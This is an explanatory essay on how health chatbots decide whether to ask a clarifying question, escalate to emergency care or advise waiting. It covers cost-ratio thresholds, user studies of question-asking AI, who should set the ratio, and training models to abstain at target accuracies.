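Suppose the chatbot first asks whether one side of the body feels weak. Eight of the 10 people with an emergency say yes, as do 9 of the other 90. The chatbot sends these 17 people to hospital and tells the other 83, including two with an emergency, to wait. The total harm falls by 61 units to 29, with 9 from false alarms and 20 from missed emergencies. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the delay does less than 0.61 units of harm per person.

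A question helps only if the answer could change the advice. With this question and R = 10, it could when the initial risk is between about 1% and 31%. Above 31%, the risk stays over the escalation threshold even if the user says no, so the chatbot should escalate at once. Below 1%, the risk stays under the threshold even if the user says yes. These limits are the lower and upper thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer described for medical tests, and any harm from the delay in asking narrows the range between them.

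The calculation assumes that everyone answers the question. If people who don't answer stay at home, asking is still better than sending everyone to hospital at R = 10 as long as at least 14% of users answer. At R = 20, at least 73% must answer, because each missed emergency counts twice as much. A chatbot can reduce this risk by including the urgent advice with the question: "If one side of your body feels weak, call an ambulance now. Does it?"

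Models often fail to ask for information they need, and accurate probabilities do not fix this by themselves. In the CARE-Bench test, Jev could choose "ask for information" as one of four actions, but did so in only 3 of the 37 situations that called for it. When the researchers asked it separately whether it had enough information to recommend care, it correctly flagged 36 of the 37, but also flagged over half of the 98 situations where it already had enough.

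They also tried a stricter threshold for this question, chosen on other cases so that the model would ask in at most 10% of the situations where it already had enough information. On the new cases, the model asked in 15 of the 98 situations where it had enough information (15%), and recognised 26 of the 37 that needed a question. Some of the excess over 10% could be chance, but it shows why a threshold needs testing on new cases. Neither threshold takes R into account. A better rule would estimate how each possible answer would change the risk, and ask only if the expected benefit exceeded the harm from waiting.

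### Whether people like being asked

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google studied this in *Towards Better Health Conversations* with 163 Americans who brought their own health questions. The researchers developed a "Wayfinding AI" that asks about a user's situation, and improved it over four studies.

In the first study, 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. In the second study, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only 1 of 10 participants answered the questions directly. Some had not noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. If a chatbot asks about one-sided weakness in the fourth paragraph of its answer, the question is likely to go unanswered.

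After a third study, on page layouts, the researchers put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far beside them. In the final study, 130 people used both this version and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot, without knowing which was which. When they compared the two directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its replies and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which they would use next time.

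These results suggest that most people don't mind relevant questions. They are weaker evidence that people will wait for advice, because in the largest study an answer was always on the screen. The new layout may explain some of the preference. The studies did not measure whether participants made better decisions about seeking care, and the final one excluded questions about mental health. Someone with chest pain may also be less patient than the participants in the earlier studies, who asked about things like tinnitus, weight gain and knee pain.

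### Who should set the cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues argue that a system should ask for the user's or institution's priorities, or else apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. This leaves open who should decide when people disagree.

The patient has the strongest claim to choose R, since a missed emergency mainly harms the patient. But a frightened person is in a poor position to choose a number, and the burden of a crowded waiting room falls on others. Clinicians know how quickly each condition becomes dangerous, though two of them may choose different ratios for the same patient. A hospital knows how many extra visits it can handle, but its finances could influence its choice, since it gains from a high R when it has empty beds and from a low R when it is full. A developer may worry more about headlines over a missed stroke than about thousands of needless visits. A regulator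 is more independent, but a single national ratio would suit neither a remote clinic nor a city hospital.

Dividing the decision among several parties would probably work best. A regulator could require developers to publish their default ratio and test for both false alarms and missed emergencies. A hospital could then adjust the ratio within limits, and a patient could ask for more caution. A patient's circumstances may be reasons for both more and less caution. For someone who lives alone two hours from a hospital, a needless trip is a greater burden, but waiting until the symptoms get worse is also more dangerous.

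OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, divides authority in a similar way. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Under this scheme, a hospital that built its own triage tool could choose a cost ratio, as long as the resulting advice stayed within OpenAI's boundaries.

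The values behind the document are compatible with many ratios. One of the goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to "prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others". The October 2026 version, which the company introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, instead groups its guidance under five values, including harm minimisation, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

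These values can conflict in triage. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, which would favour escalating when a stroke is possible. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, which would favour explaining the risk and letting the user decide. Care includes following professional norms, which differ between specialties. OpenAI has also written of AI systems that people need clearer expectations about "what tradeoffs they embody". Publishing a health chatbot's missed-emergency and false-alarm rates would be a direct way to meet that need.

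### The case for putting costs into training

A separate threshold works best where software makes a distinct decision, such as placing a patient in a queue. Many models adjust when a prompt states how bad a missed emergency is relative to a false alarm, but in an ordinary chatbot conversation, someone who writes "I feel dizzy" at midnight does not specify this. The chatbot therefore needs a sensible default, and training is one way to supply it.

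A free-text reply also has no visible threshold. To apply one, the developer would have to detect that a message may describe an emergency, ask the model for a probability, compare it with the threshold, and ensure the reply follows the decision. An error at any of these steps could produce a reply that mentions an ambulance but tells the user to rest. Training on the replies can penalise that outcome directly.

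He and colleagues tested a method that combines some advantages of both approaches. The prompt gives a target accuracy, such as 90%, and the model must answer or abstain so that at least 90% of its answers are right. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) points, where p is the target. The target varies during training, so one model learns to follow many targets without an outside rule.

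An earlier attempt at this had failed because the model ignored the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning, which divides the rewards for several sampled responses to the same question by the spread of those rewards. When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them no longer matters after the division. The same step could cancel the effect of R in triage. Among sampled replies to one emergency, those that escalate might get 0 and those that say "wait" might get −20. After the division, the −20 penalty has the same effect as a penalty of −1, so a developer who set R to 20 would actually be training with R = 1.

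He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. At the 90% target, however, it still made about twice as many errors as the prompt allowed.

They also compared this built-in method with RLCR plus a separate threshold on the stated confidence. The score rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones according to the target. RLCR with the threshold scored higher on the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214), while the built-in method scored higher on a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). Neither approach was clearly better, and the tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, not triage.

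Another obstacle is that the highest target used in training was 90%, which corresponds to R = 9 if "answer" means telling the user to wait and "abstain" means escalating. A ratio of 20 would need a target above 95%. At that level, even a model that escalates too little rarely gives a wrong "wait", so training would need a very large number of cases with known outcomes to correct it.
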